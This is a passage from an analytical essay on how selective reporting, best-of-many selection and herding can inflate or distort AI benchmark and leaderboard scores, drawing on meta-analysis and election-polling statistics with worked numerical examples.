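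The cost of running a test is another possibility. Results from expensive tests are less likely to appear, but these are often long agentic tasks, where some companies' models are especially strong. Rules about access come closer to meeting both conditions. For example, ARC Prize's objection to Anthropic's data retention had nothing to do with how well Claude Fable 5 solves puzzles. But that objection explains why an independent score is missing, not why a developer chose to withhold one, and such cases are rare. Audits of randomly chosen tests would satisfy both conditions by design.

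### Methods from meta-analysis

Researchers who combine the results of many studies have a similar problem, because journals prefer striking findings. Their methods don't need an instrument, but each depends on some other assumption.

A *funnel plot* plots each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies should scatter widely and those from large studies narrowly, around the same average. If the small studies average higher than the large ones, unfavourable small studies may be missing. For benchmarks, we could plot each published score minus its predicted score against the benchmark's number of questions. If the true accuracy were 85% and only the higher-scoring half of results were published, the average published score would be too high by about 5 points on a mathematics competition with 30 questions, 2 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, which has about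 12,000 questions.

The funnel plot assumes that a test's size is unrelated to how good the developer's models really are at it. This is doubtful because many small tests cover competition mathematics or costly agentic tasks, in which some companies specialise. The plot also can't detect a company that hides results from tests its models are truly bad at, since those omissions leave no pattern related to test size.

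*Selection models* estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. Andrews and Kasy developed an influential version in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019). Suppose a developer has published 30 scores above prediction and 10 below. If its results were equally likely to fall on either side and it published all the higher scores, it published only a third of the lower ones. With a standard deviation of 3 points, its published average is about 1.2 points too high. Counting each lower score three times would remove the bias. These weights depend on the score itself, unlike Howe's importance weights.

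This method fails if the developer publishes no bad results, because there are then none to give extra weight to. It also needs predictions from a source that the selection has not affected. If the predictions came from the same inflated scores, the 30 and 10 might look like 20 and 20.

Andrews and Kasy also show how to use systematic replications, which may be the most practical approach for AI. Since Epoch AI reports good and bad results alike, we could check whether developers omit the tests on which Epoch AI finds their models weak. Suppose Epoch AI's scores for a company's models are higher than predicted in 20 cases and lower than predicted in another 20. If the company published its own scores for 18 of the higher cases but only 9 of the lower ones, it was half as likely to publish where its models were weak. This comparison wouldn't detect a company that hid unlucky runs, and Epoch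 AI runs too few benchmarks itself to supply many cases per company.

*Worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski developed, avoid assumptions about why data are missing. They give the range of answers that the missing values would allow. Suppose a company ran 40 tests and published 30 of them, with an average of 80%:

| Assumption about the 10 withheld scores | Average over all 40 tests |
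|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 60% to 85% |
| On average, no higher than the published scores | 60% to 80% |
| On average, no higher and at most 10 points lower | 77.5% to 80% |

Readers can choose how many of the table's assumptions to accept. Without any assumptions, the width of the range in points equals the percentage of scores that are missing. In the BenchPress table, 76.7% of the cells are empty, so the range is about 77 points wide, which is too wide to be useful. The method would become useful if companies disclosed which tests they had run, even without the scores.

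### Epoch AI's test for benchmark gaming

If AI developers mostly report benchmarks that suit their models, or train their models for those benchmarks, the models should look more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this with their common capability scale. They took nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported and ten that none of them had, all from 2024 or later, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group.

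Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's main rate of 0.55 units a year. The paper's figure is a sixth, which would fit its faster estimate of 0.69 units a year for the period since spring 2024. At GPT-5's level, the difference would be about 3 points on GPQA Diamond.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeated the comparison with random divisions of the benchmarks. The p-value averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or strategic reporting. But a test with only 19 benchmarks is weak. A p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, so the data are compatible with a difference of 0.3 units, or about half a year's progress.

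The comparison also counts a benchmark as reported for every model if any of the eight developers ever cited a score on it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, would still count as reported for an OpenAI model launched after the company stopped using the test. The comparison therefore can't detect when a developer omits a test for one model.

Most of the scores in both groups probably came from independent testers, because the benchmarks for which Epoch AI relies on developers' scores are nearly all older than 2024. The test is therefore better at detecting models that do unusually well on popular benchmarks than at detecting companies that hide bad scores.

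### Evidence of dropped benchmarks

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of selective reporting, including failing to report negative results, choosing only benchmarks on which a model wins, and narrowing a benchmark until the model wins. The paper gives examples but doesn't estimate how common these practices are.

No one appears to have published a count of the benchmarks that companies drop between one launch and the next. The closest substitute comes from Baack and colleagues, who recorded 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases. Of these, 38.5% appeared in only one release, and 63.2% were each used by only one developer. The most common benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases.

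These figures show how hard it is to compare models from launch posts, but the 38.5% figure doesn't measure how often companies drop benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were new, and others may suit only one kind of model. The study covers a single year, so a benchmark that first appeared in December had little chance to appear again. It also leaves out system cards, where a company may have moved a benchmark it no longer advertised.

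*What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored how much developers disclosed about the initial training of their models and compared releases within the same family. In 24 comparisons, disclosure fell more often than it rose, and the total score sometimes stayed stable even though particular information was lost. Older releases may have had an advantage because their developers had more time to add documentation. This kind of comparison would also suit benchmark reporting, where a study could list the tests missing from each new launch post and check how the model does when outsiders run them.

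Some omissions have good explanations. Before OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. These faults affect every company's scores, so dropping the tests doesn't in itself suggest that a company is hiding a bad result. Still, a company has more reason to look for faults in a test its models do badly on, so even well-justified omissions could make its remaining results look slightly too good.

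Companies do publish some bad results. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi notes that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on MRCR v2, a test of finding the right item among many similar ones in a long text, while Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%. thezvi attributes the gap to the older model's very large thinking budget, which the new one doesn't support.

Anthropic was already phasing out MRCR in favour of GraphWalks, which it considered closer to how people use long texts. It had left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and planned to do the same for later models. Those gaps would be indistinguishable in a statistical model from gaps left by a company hiding bad results.

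## Correcting scores chosen as the best of many

A company can report selectively even if it reports every benchmark. If it tests several versions of a model, several prompts or several runs and publishes the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if every measurement was fair. The highest score tends to reflect luck as well as ability, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. Statisticians call this upward bias the *winner's curse*. It occurs when the same noisy measurements are used both to choose the best result and to estimate its score.

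### The size of the bias

Suppose *M* versions are equally good, and their measured scores scatter independently around the true value in a normal distribution with standard error σ. On average, the highest score is too high by:

bias = *c* × σ, where *c* = *M* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*M*−1) d*x*

As in Heckman's equations, φ is the height of the normal curve at *x* and Φ is the area under it to the left of *x*. Any of the *M* scores can be the highest, and the probability that the other *M* − 1 all fall below it is Φ(*x*)^(*M*−1). A common approximation for *c* is √(2 ln *M*), but this is an upper limit. For 27 versions it gives 2.57, while the exact value is 2.00.

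On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Between evenly matched models, one point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. After 3,000 votes at even odds, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.91 percentage points, which is about 6.3 Elo points. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the top rating will on average be about 2.00 standard errors too high, or 2.00 × 6.3 ≈ 13 points.

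| Equal variants tested | *c* | Bias with 3,000 votes each | Bias with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

A 13-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, but models on the leaderboard are often close enough for 13 points to change their order.

On a fixed benchmark, every version answers the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores together. Only noise that differs between versions adds bias when the best score is chosen. For a model that scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, this noise has a standard error of about 1.8 points if half the variance comes from randomness in the answers. The best of five equally good runs would then be about 2.1 points too high. OpenAI's 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra was the highest score at any effort setting. If four effort settings were equally good, the same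 calculation gives a bias of 1.0 point, more than Astra's 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-documented case. It analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. It also sampled Arena comparisons from January to March 2025, asking the anonymous models which developer had made them. It counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's vision leaderboard. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them.

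The leaderboard included only publicly available models, under rules published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, so the scores of rejected variants stayed private. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Both sides of the dispute that followed had a stake in its outcome. Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The Arena has since built a business on testing models, with annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

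Singh and colleagues directly tested the effect of multiple submissions by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied correctly that this gap was within the expected noise, since the published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. But noise alone can produce the winner's curse. A company that could publish only the higher score would have gained about 8 points over the average of the two.

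The researchers also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so one version was probably better at the Arena's test.

### What the simulation measured

The biggest dispute was about a simulation in which a company tests more and more model variants and keeps the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the gain in score inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

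The Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the scores themselves, and that this choice determined the result. It gives the bias from noise as a constant times √(log *M*/*n*) for *M* tests and *n* votes. The Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and real Arena data, and found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from the formula above. Ties may explain part of the difference, because they make the results less variable.

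The Arena also argues that the simulation confuses noise with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. To separate the two, suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ. The share of the winner's lead over the average variant that comes from luck is then:

σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Picking the best of 20 variants gains 50 points only if the variants' measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, the sampling error σ is 6.3, so luck accounts for about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 come from real differences in how well the variants perform on the Arena.

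The Arena is therefore right that the simulation greatly overstates the statistical error, but the Arena's own estimate may be too low in some cases. The Arena assumes at least 3,000 votes per variant, but its current policy sets a minimum of 1,000, and the intervals for the Aya-Vision models suggest they received about 1,000 each. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would score 22 points too high.

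Singh and colleagues go further and argue that this selection makes rankings unfair. A company that chooses from 27 variants can rank above one that submits a single model, even if the first company's models are worse on average. If both companies release exactly what they tested, both scores are valid, but the ranking still partly reflects how many variants each company tried.

They also said that only some companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. The Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It counted nine private tests for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules were not clear enough.

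### Access to the Arena's data

Private testing also gives companies more of the prompts that Arena visitors write. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models received about another 9%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. The Arena objected to the 9% figure, but its own figure of 40.9% covers all open models and is close to that total.

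These prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts for which another AI model judges the answers. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a training mix of 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

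The Arena replied that the experiment is not evidence of gains on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard doesn't use human votes. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, so the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is uncertain. Collecting more votes would not remove such a gain, because the model really would be better at answering Arena prompts.

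### The Arena's policy now

After the paper appeared, the Arena planned to label a new model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly 10 equally strong variants could have kept a bias of about 10 points without the provisional label.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, has no such threshold. The score of any model tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many.

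Companies can still test multiple variants, with no fixed limit, and withdraw them, and the Arena shares the results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the Arena has adopted neither proposal for unreleased models. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, however, the company can't stop the test, and the Arena will publish the score.

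### Luck, unreleased variants and extra computation

A high score chosen from several can have different causes, and fresh data fix only one of them:

| Reason for the higher score | Result of testing the same version again | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gain disappears | Use the new score |
| A tuned version that the public can't use | The gain remains | Test the released version |
| More computation per answer | The gain remains | Report the setting and its cost |

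Llama 4 is an example of the second. Meta's leaderboard entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model optimised for human preference. The Arena then added the version Meta had released. More votes on the experimental version would only have confirmed its high rating, so subtracting an estimate of the winner's curse would not have solved the problem.

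The Arena now requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before general release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Extra computation can produce gains far too large to be luck. For example, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. Anyone who pays for maximum effort can expect the higher performance, so correcting that score downwards would be a mistake.

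Correcting for multiple attempts, which added 11 points to Astra's score on SRE-Bench, is less straightforward. Users benefit from extra attempts only if they can tell which one worked. In software, an automatic test can often identify it. If only the benchmark's answer key can identify the correct attempt, the higher score overstates how useful the model is in practice.

### Fresh data and split samples

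The simplest way to correct for luck is to choose the winner with one set of data and score it with another. This is easy for the Arena, which gets new votes all the time. If a variant's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the Arena adds 3,000 fresh votes to the old ones, the bias falls to about 6 points. After 27,000 fresh votes, it is 1.3. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once, but the score would be noisier at first.

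Scores are harder to correct when the benchmark's questions are fixed. An independent rerun of the winner on the same questions would reveal the bias that came from luck in its answers. But if a company has tried many prompts, the winning prompt may happen to suit those particular questions. It would keep that advantage in every rerun, and only new questions could remove it.

When there are no new questions, a company can split the ones it has. It could choose the best prompt on 99 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and report that prompt's score on the other 99. For a model near 85%, this raises the standard error from 2.5 to 3.6 points. In the earlier example with five equally good runs, the best score on all 198 questions has a typical error of about 3.0 points, including the bias, so splitting can make a single score less accurate. Over many tests, though, the random errors average out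 and the bias doesn't, so splitting is still better for comparing companies.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a procedure called SIREN that uses the questions more efficiently. They designed it for automated searches in which software tries many prompts and keeps the most promising. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of prompts.
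2. Take questions that the search did not use and divide them randomly into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat this for several random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

SIREN calculates a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts. This captures a question's effect on both the choice of weights and the final score.

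Zhang and colleagues first simulated prompts of identical quality on a test of 500 questions, so that any apparent advantage was luck:

| Prompts tried | Bias of the best score | Bias of SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 points | −0.2 |
| 5 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| 20 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| 50 | +4.0 | −0.3 |

The middle column is close to what the formula for *c* predicts if we exclude the noise from testing all prompts on the same questions. The bias also distorted rankings. When one system was tested with 50 prompts and an equally good one with 3, the first had the higher best score 94% of the time.

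The results with real models need more careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two search methods. The best score exceeded a common reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average differences from that value were between −0.2 and +0.1 points.

But the reference value was the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, and in these experiments the weights were almost equal. A prompt with 40% accuracy got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. So most of the difference is probably the gap between the best prompt and an average one, which is a real gain for anyone who uses the best prompt.

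An appendix to the paper compares the methods more fairly, measuring each against the result it was meant to estimate. On that basis, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's estimate was 0.05 points too low. Their average errors, ignoring direction, were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.24 points. In the simulation, SIREN removes the winner's curse when prompts are equally good, but these real searches had little of it.

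Outsiders can't apply SIREN to a launch post, because the method requires every shortlisted prompt's result on each question. If a company disclosed only the number of versions it had tried, we could still subtract *c* × σ from the reported score, but this would usually overcorrect because the versions are unlikely to be equally good.

### Taking the maximum in an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a version of this problem because Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across effort settings and hosting companies. Averaging the scores would avoid the winner's curse, but faults at hosting companies would then make some models look weaker than they are.

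The maximum still includes some luck, and it tends to include more when a model is tested with more settings. The effect should be small on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI runs most models 16 times. With five equally good settings, averaging over 16 runs reduces the bias from 2.1 points to about 0.5. Benchmarks with a single run per setting would keep the full bias. If all its scores were 2 points too high, a model at GPT-5's level would appear almost two months ahead of its true position, based on the earlier conversion from GPQA Diamond scores.

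This could slightly exaggerate the progress from older models, which had only one setting, to newer ones with adjustable effort. The effect would be a one-time jump, and would keep making progress look faster only if the number of settings kept growing. Where Epoch AI has 16 runs for each setting, it could avoid the bias by using eight runs per setting to choose the best setting, then reporting that setting's score on its other eight runs.

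## Herding among pollsters and whether developers do it

*Herding* means adjusting or withholding results so that the published ones are closer to other people's results than chance would explain. Pollsters may do this to avoid standing out, whereas a company that hides results usually wants to look better. A firm with an unusual poll might reweight its respondents until the result looks normal, or it might not publish the poll. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) notes that this need not be malicious, because the firm may fear that it has made a mistake.

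Herding makes a polling average less reliable than it looks. If half the firms copy the other half, an average of 20 polls contains only about ten independent measurements.

The standard test for herding compares the spread of the published polls with the spread that sampling error alone would produce. A spread smaller than that suggests herding.

### Silver's calculation for 2024

Just before the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver applied this test to 249 October polls from the seven swing states. The median poll had 800 respondents. If each candidate has 49% support, the standard error of the lead in a poll of that size is:

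√((0.49 + 0.49)/800) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

Such a poll should therefore show a lead of less than 2.5 points only a little more than half the time. Hot Air (2024) quotes Silver's figures for polls of different sizes, which range from about 40% for the smallest (400 people) to almost 95% for the largest (5,686). He expected 55% of all the polls, or about 137, to fall within 2.5 points of a tie, but 193 (78%) did. If the polls were independent random samples, the odds against at least that many were 9.5 trillion to 1. In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were that close.

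The calculation assumes that every state was exactly tied and that no firm had a house effect. Both assumptions favor the pollsters, because dropping either would lower the expected number of close polls. But the calculation also treats each poll as a simple random sample, and Silver's critics focused on that assumption.

### Weighting by past vote

Prospect's *US election pollsters weren’t as far off as people think* (2024) explains the objection with an imaginary election in Narnia. Half the voters live in the north and all vote for the Lion, and the other half live in the south and all vote for the Witch. A random sample might include too many northerners by chance, but a pollster who takes exactly half the sample from each region will get the right result every time, without looking at anyone else's poll.

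According to Prospect, more than 90% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters stayed with him, and a similar share of Joe Biden's moved to Kamala Harris. A pollster who weights the sample to match the 2020 result therefore removes much of the random variation in the poll's results.

Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated a similar electorate. In his example, 45% of voters lean Democratic and back the Democrat with probability 0.9, 45% lean Republican and do so with probability 0.1, and the other 10% are evenly split. The variance per respondent is:

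random sample: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

weighted sample: 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.106

The standard error is proportional to the square root of this variance, so weighting cuts it by about 35%. The effect on Silver's test is large. For a poll of 900 people, which has the 55% chance that he expected on average:

| Type of poll | Standard error of the lead | Chance of landing within 2.5 points of a tie |
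|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.3 points | 55% |
| Weighted, with Wang's three groups | 2.1 | 76% |
| Weighted, with two equal groups that are 90% loyal | 2.0 | 79% |

By Wang's numbers, if every pollster had weighted by past vote, about 188 of the 249 polls should have shown a close race, give or take 7. Silver's count of 193 would then be unremarkable. But if only half the polls had used such weights, the expected number would be about 163, and 193 would be about four standard deviations too high. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many firms weighted by past vote and how well past vote predicted people's choices.

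Later evidence mostly supports the critics. The American Association for Public Opinion Research tested the 2024 polls for herding and found no evidence of it. Its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) attributes the low spread to pollsters' wider use of political variables in choosing and weighting their samples. Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* reports preliminary findings that the firms that relied most on such weighting also had smaller errors. In Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, however, Silver still gives herding some of the credit for the polls' low average error.

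Some firms' results remain hard to explain. Silver singled out Redfield & Wilton, which had both candidates at 47% or 48% in all seven swing states. If all seven states were tied, each sample had 800 people, and weighting reduced the standard error to 2.1 points, all seven polls would land within 1.5 points of a tie about once in 90 attempts. That is suspicious, but Silver chose this firm because its results looked odd, and with dozens of firms polling, one such run could be luck.

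The same question came up in the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis that found less variation than expected between polls in 13 of 27 races and suggested weighting by 2024 vote as one possible reason. This weighting depends on people reporting their past vote accurately. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, find that a disproportionate number of Trump's 2024 voters no longer say they voted for him, especially those unhappy with his performance. If people misreport their past vote to fit their present view, weighting by it could make the polls agree more closely while making them all less accurate.

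### Telling herding from good weighting

The spread alone cannot separate the two explanations. Cademartori gives a simple model of herding in which a pollster moves its own result a fraction λ of the way towards the consensus:

published result = (1 − λ) × own result + λ × consensus

If the consensus is fixed, this multiplies the random spread by 1 − λ. Random samples would produce Silver's 78% only if λ were about 0.38, which means a firm that found a 5-point lead would publish a lead of about 3 points. Weighting that reduces the standard error by 38% would give the same spread.

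Cademartori added this mechanism to *The Economist*'s election model because national polls from the last ten days of a campaign varied much less than the model predicted. The revised model fitted much better, particularly when the consensus had to resemble the average of recent polls. Herding could therefore explain the low spread, but the better fit isn't strong evidence that herding occurred, because the original model didn't allow for weighting to reduce sampling error.

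Raw data allow a better test. Before the 2015 British general election, the final polls from all nine members of the British Polling Council showed the two main parties tied or 1 point apart. The Conservatives won by 6.6 points. The subsequent inquiry found that the variance in the Conservative lead across polls, after allowing for sample size, had halved during the campaign. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but the test had little power because there were few polls.

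The inquiry also had the pollsters' raw data. Five firms had changed their methods during the campaign, but applying their old methods to the final polls raised the variance by less than 10%. It would have had to double to explain the whole decline. Applying the same weights to every firm's data had a larger effect, producing results that ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead. The pollsters' own choices had therefore made their results more alike, but most of those choices predated the campaign, and each firm may have had good reasons for them. The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed and that deliberate collusion was unlikely.

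### Polls usually vary too much

In most elections, the polls vary more than random sampling would predict. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, studied presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. They wrote the variance of a poll as:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and τ² is the remaining variance. Their model lets opinion drift from day to day, so it doesn't count real changes in opinion as polling error. An earlier model that allowed only a straight-line trend had put the excess margin of error for presidential races two to three times as high. Some excess remained in the new model, and it was much larger in Senate races.

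These results don't rule out herding, because the model does not allow τ² to be negative. If pollsters herded in one election, the model's estimate of the excess spread could only be close to zero. But the results suggest that the standard test is too lenient. Suppose that sampling normally produces a spread of 3.5 points on the lead and differences in method produce a spread of 2 points, which combine to about 4.0. Herding could then reduce the total spread by an eighth without bringing it below the 3.5 points expected from sampling alone.

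So the test can err in both directions. It can accuse firms that weight well and miss firms that herd a little.

### Different models have no common true score

The test for herding works on polls because the firms all measure the same race. If five developers each publish a GPQA Diamond score for their own model, the scores measure five different models, so nobody knows how far apart they should be.

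Suppose the true scores of five models have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and luck in the models' answers adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The published scores should then have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If all five developers moved their results 40% of the way towards the average, it would fall to about 1.1. That is still more than luck alone would produce, so an outsider would see five slightly different models and no sign of herding.

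It is also easy to mistake closely bunched scores for herding. Scores on an old test bunch together near 100% because the best models can answer nearly all of the questions. Clear evidence of a problem would require a spread smaller than chance variation in the answers would produce, and only extreme herding would make it that small.

Developers also have less reason than pollsters to herd. Pollsters attract little blame when they are wrong along with everyone else, but developers have little to advertise when their models only match their rivals. Developers may feel some pressure to avoid implausibly high scores, which invite scrutiny. IQuest-Coder's surprisingly high score on SWE-bench, for example, turned out to come from a faulty test environment. But a developer would normally want to publish a surprisingly high score that appeared valid.

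### Several testers of one model

The test makes more sense when several organisations evaluate the same model, since they are measuring the same thing. But they also use the same questions, so their scores should differ by less than the usual formula implies.

For a model with 85% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points. If half the variance comes from the choice of questions, single runs by different testers will scatter by only about 1.8 points. An analyst who expected 2.5 would estimate λ at about 0.3, even though nobody had herded. If every tester averaged 16 runs, the scatter would fall to about 0.4 points and the false estimate of λ would exceed 0.8. Fixed questions reduce the spread in the same way as past-vote weighting, by removing chance differences between samples.

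In Epoch AI's comparison of eight models, the gaps between its scores and the published ones were small compared with their standard errors. If those standard errors were right, gaps that small would occur only about 7% of the time, which might suggest herding. But the standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, most of which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correct standard errors were 30% lower, the probability would rise to about 38%, and the agreement would look ordinary.

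A sound test for herding would estimate the expected scatter from repeated runs with identical settings. It would also have to exclude scores that one organisation copied from another, because these agree perfectly without any herding. Setup effects widen the spread of scores, so they could still hide herding, as differences in method do in polls.

Independent testers are the most likely herders in AI, since they may adjust their setup until they reproduce the developer's score. If they examine their setup only when they disagree with the developer, they will miss mistakes that happen to produce agreement. No one appears to have measured how much this narrows the gap between developers' and independent scores.

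### Bunching just above the record

A developer gains most from a small improvement when it turns second place into first. If developers choose settings or results with this in mind, their published scores should bunch just above the previous best score.

To test this, a researcher would note the best published score on each benchmark at the time of every launch, then count the new scores up to 1 point above it and up to 1 point below. Without manipulation, the two counts should be similar. Suppose 30 scores fall within this range, 21 above and 9 below. If each side were equally likely, at least 21 of the 30 would land above about 2% of the time.

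Scores just above the record are slightly more likely than scores just below it, because new models tend to be better than old ones. If new scores average 3 points above the record with a standard deviation of 5, about 53% of those near the record should fall just above it. This hardly changes the result for 30 scores, but it would matter for several hundred. The researcher would also have to leave out benchmarks with few questions. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one answer is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can't land within 1 point of the record without matching it exactly.

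Even clear bunching could have several causes. The developer might have tried settings until the model beat the record, or withheld scores just below the record, which is a missing-data problem. It might also have kept training until the model really was better. Independent reruns could help distinguish these causes. If the lead came from lucky runs or a favourable setup, many of the scores just above the record would fall below it when someone else ran the test under standard conditions, whereas most would stay above it if the models had really improved.

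No one appears to have published such a count for AI benchmarks, and individual launches can't replace one. Bunching would produce results like GPT-6 Astra's 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond, but so would ordinary competition between two good models.

### Convergence on benchmarks and harnesses

Developers could also become more alike in how they test. Political Wire's *There Should Be a Broader Range of Poll Results* (2024) quotes the political scientists Josh Clinton and John Lapinski, who distinguish between pollsters making similar adjustments and pollsters looking to others' results. In AI, the equivalent of making similar adjustments would be using the same benchmarks, prompts and harnesses, which makes scores easier to compare but also gives them the same errors.

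The available evidence doesn't suggest that developers have converged much on which benchmarks they report. In the 2025 launches that Baack and colleagues studied, most benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. But a single year can't show a trend, and developers may report the same small core of tests while adding many of their own.

There is even less evidence about harnesses. OpenAI's use of its own features on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of divergence, but one case is weak evidence about the industry. A proper test would compare developers' settings from year to year, but most launch results don't include enough detail.

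## Errors shared by all developers, and the missing election result

Pollsters who use the same methods can all be wrong in the same direction, which is called a *shared error*. House-effect correction can't detect a shared error because it compares firms with one another, and averaging can't remove it. AI developers share errors too, because they test their models on the same questions. Pollsters can measure their error once the votes are counted, but AI developers have no equivalent result to check against.

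### What averaging leaves behind

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when voters had little time left to change their minds. The typical error was 3.5 points of vote share, or 7 points on the lead, about twice what the pollsters' margins of error implied. The usual 95% intervals contained the result for 88% of presidential polls, but only 74% of polls for governor and 73% for senator.

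The researchers then estimated the error shared by all polls of an election. It averaged 2.1 points of vote share in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Its direction varied, so the polls favoured neither party over the whole period. Within a state, polls for different offices tended to miss in the same direction (correlations of 0.39 to 0.50), perhaps because an unexpected turnout affects every race on the ballot.

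Suppose *N* sources each have an independent error with variance σ², and all of them share an error with variance *s*². The error of their average then has this variance:

variance = *s*² + σ²/*N*

More sources reduce only the second term. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution, the Senate figures imply that *s* and σ are both about 2.6 points:

| Polls in the average | Typical error | Typical error if nothing were shared |
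|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

After the first few polls, further polls hardly improve the average, but they make it look much more precise than it is.

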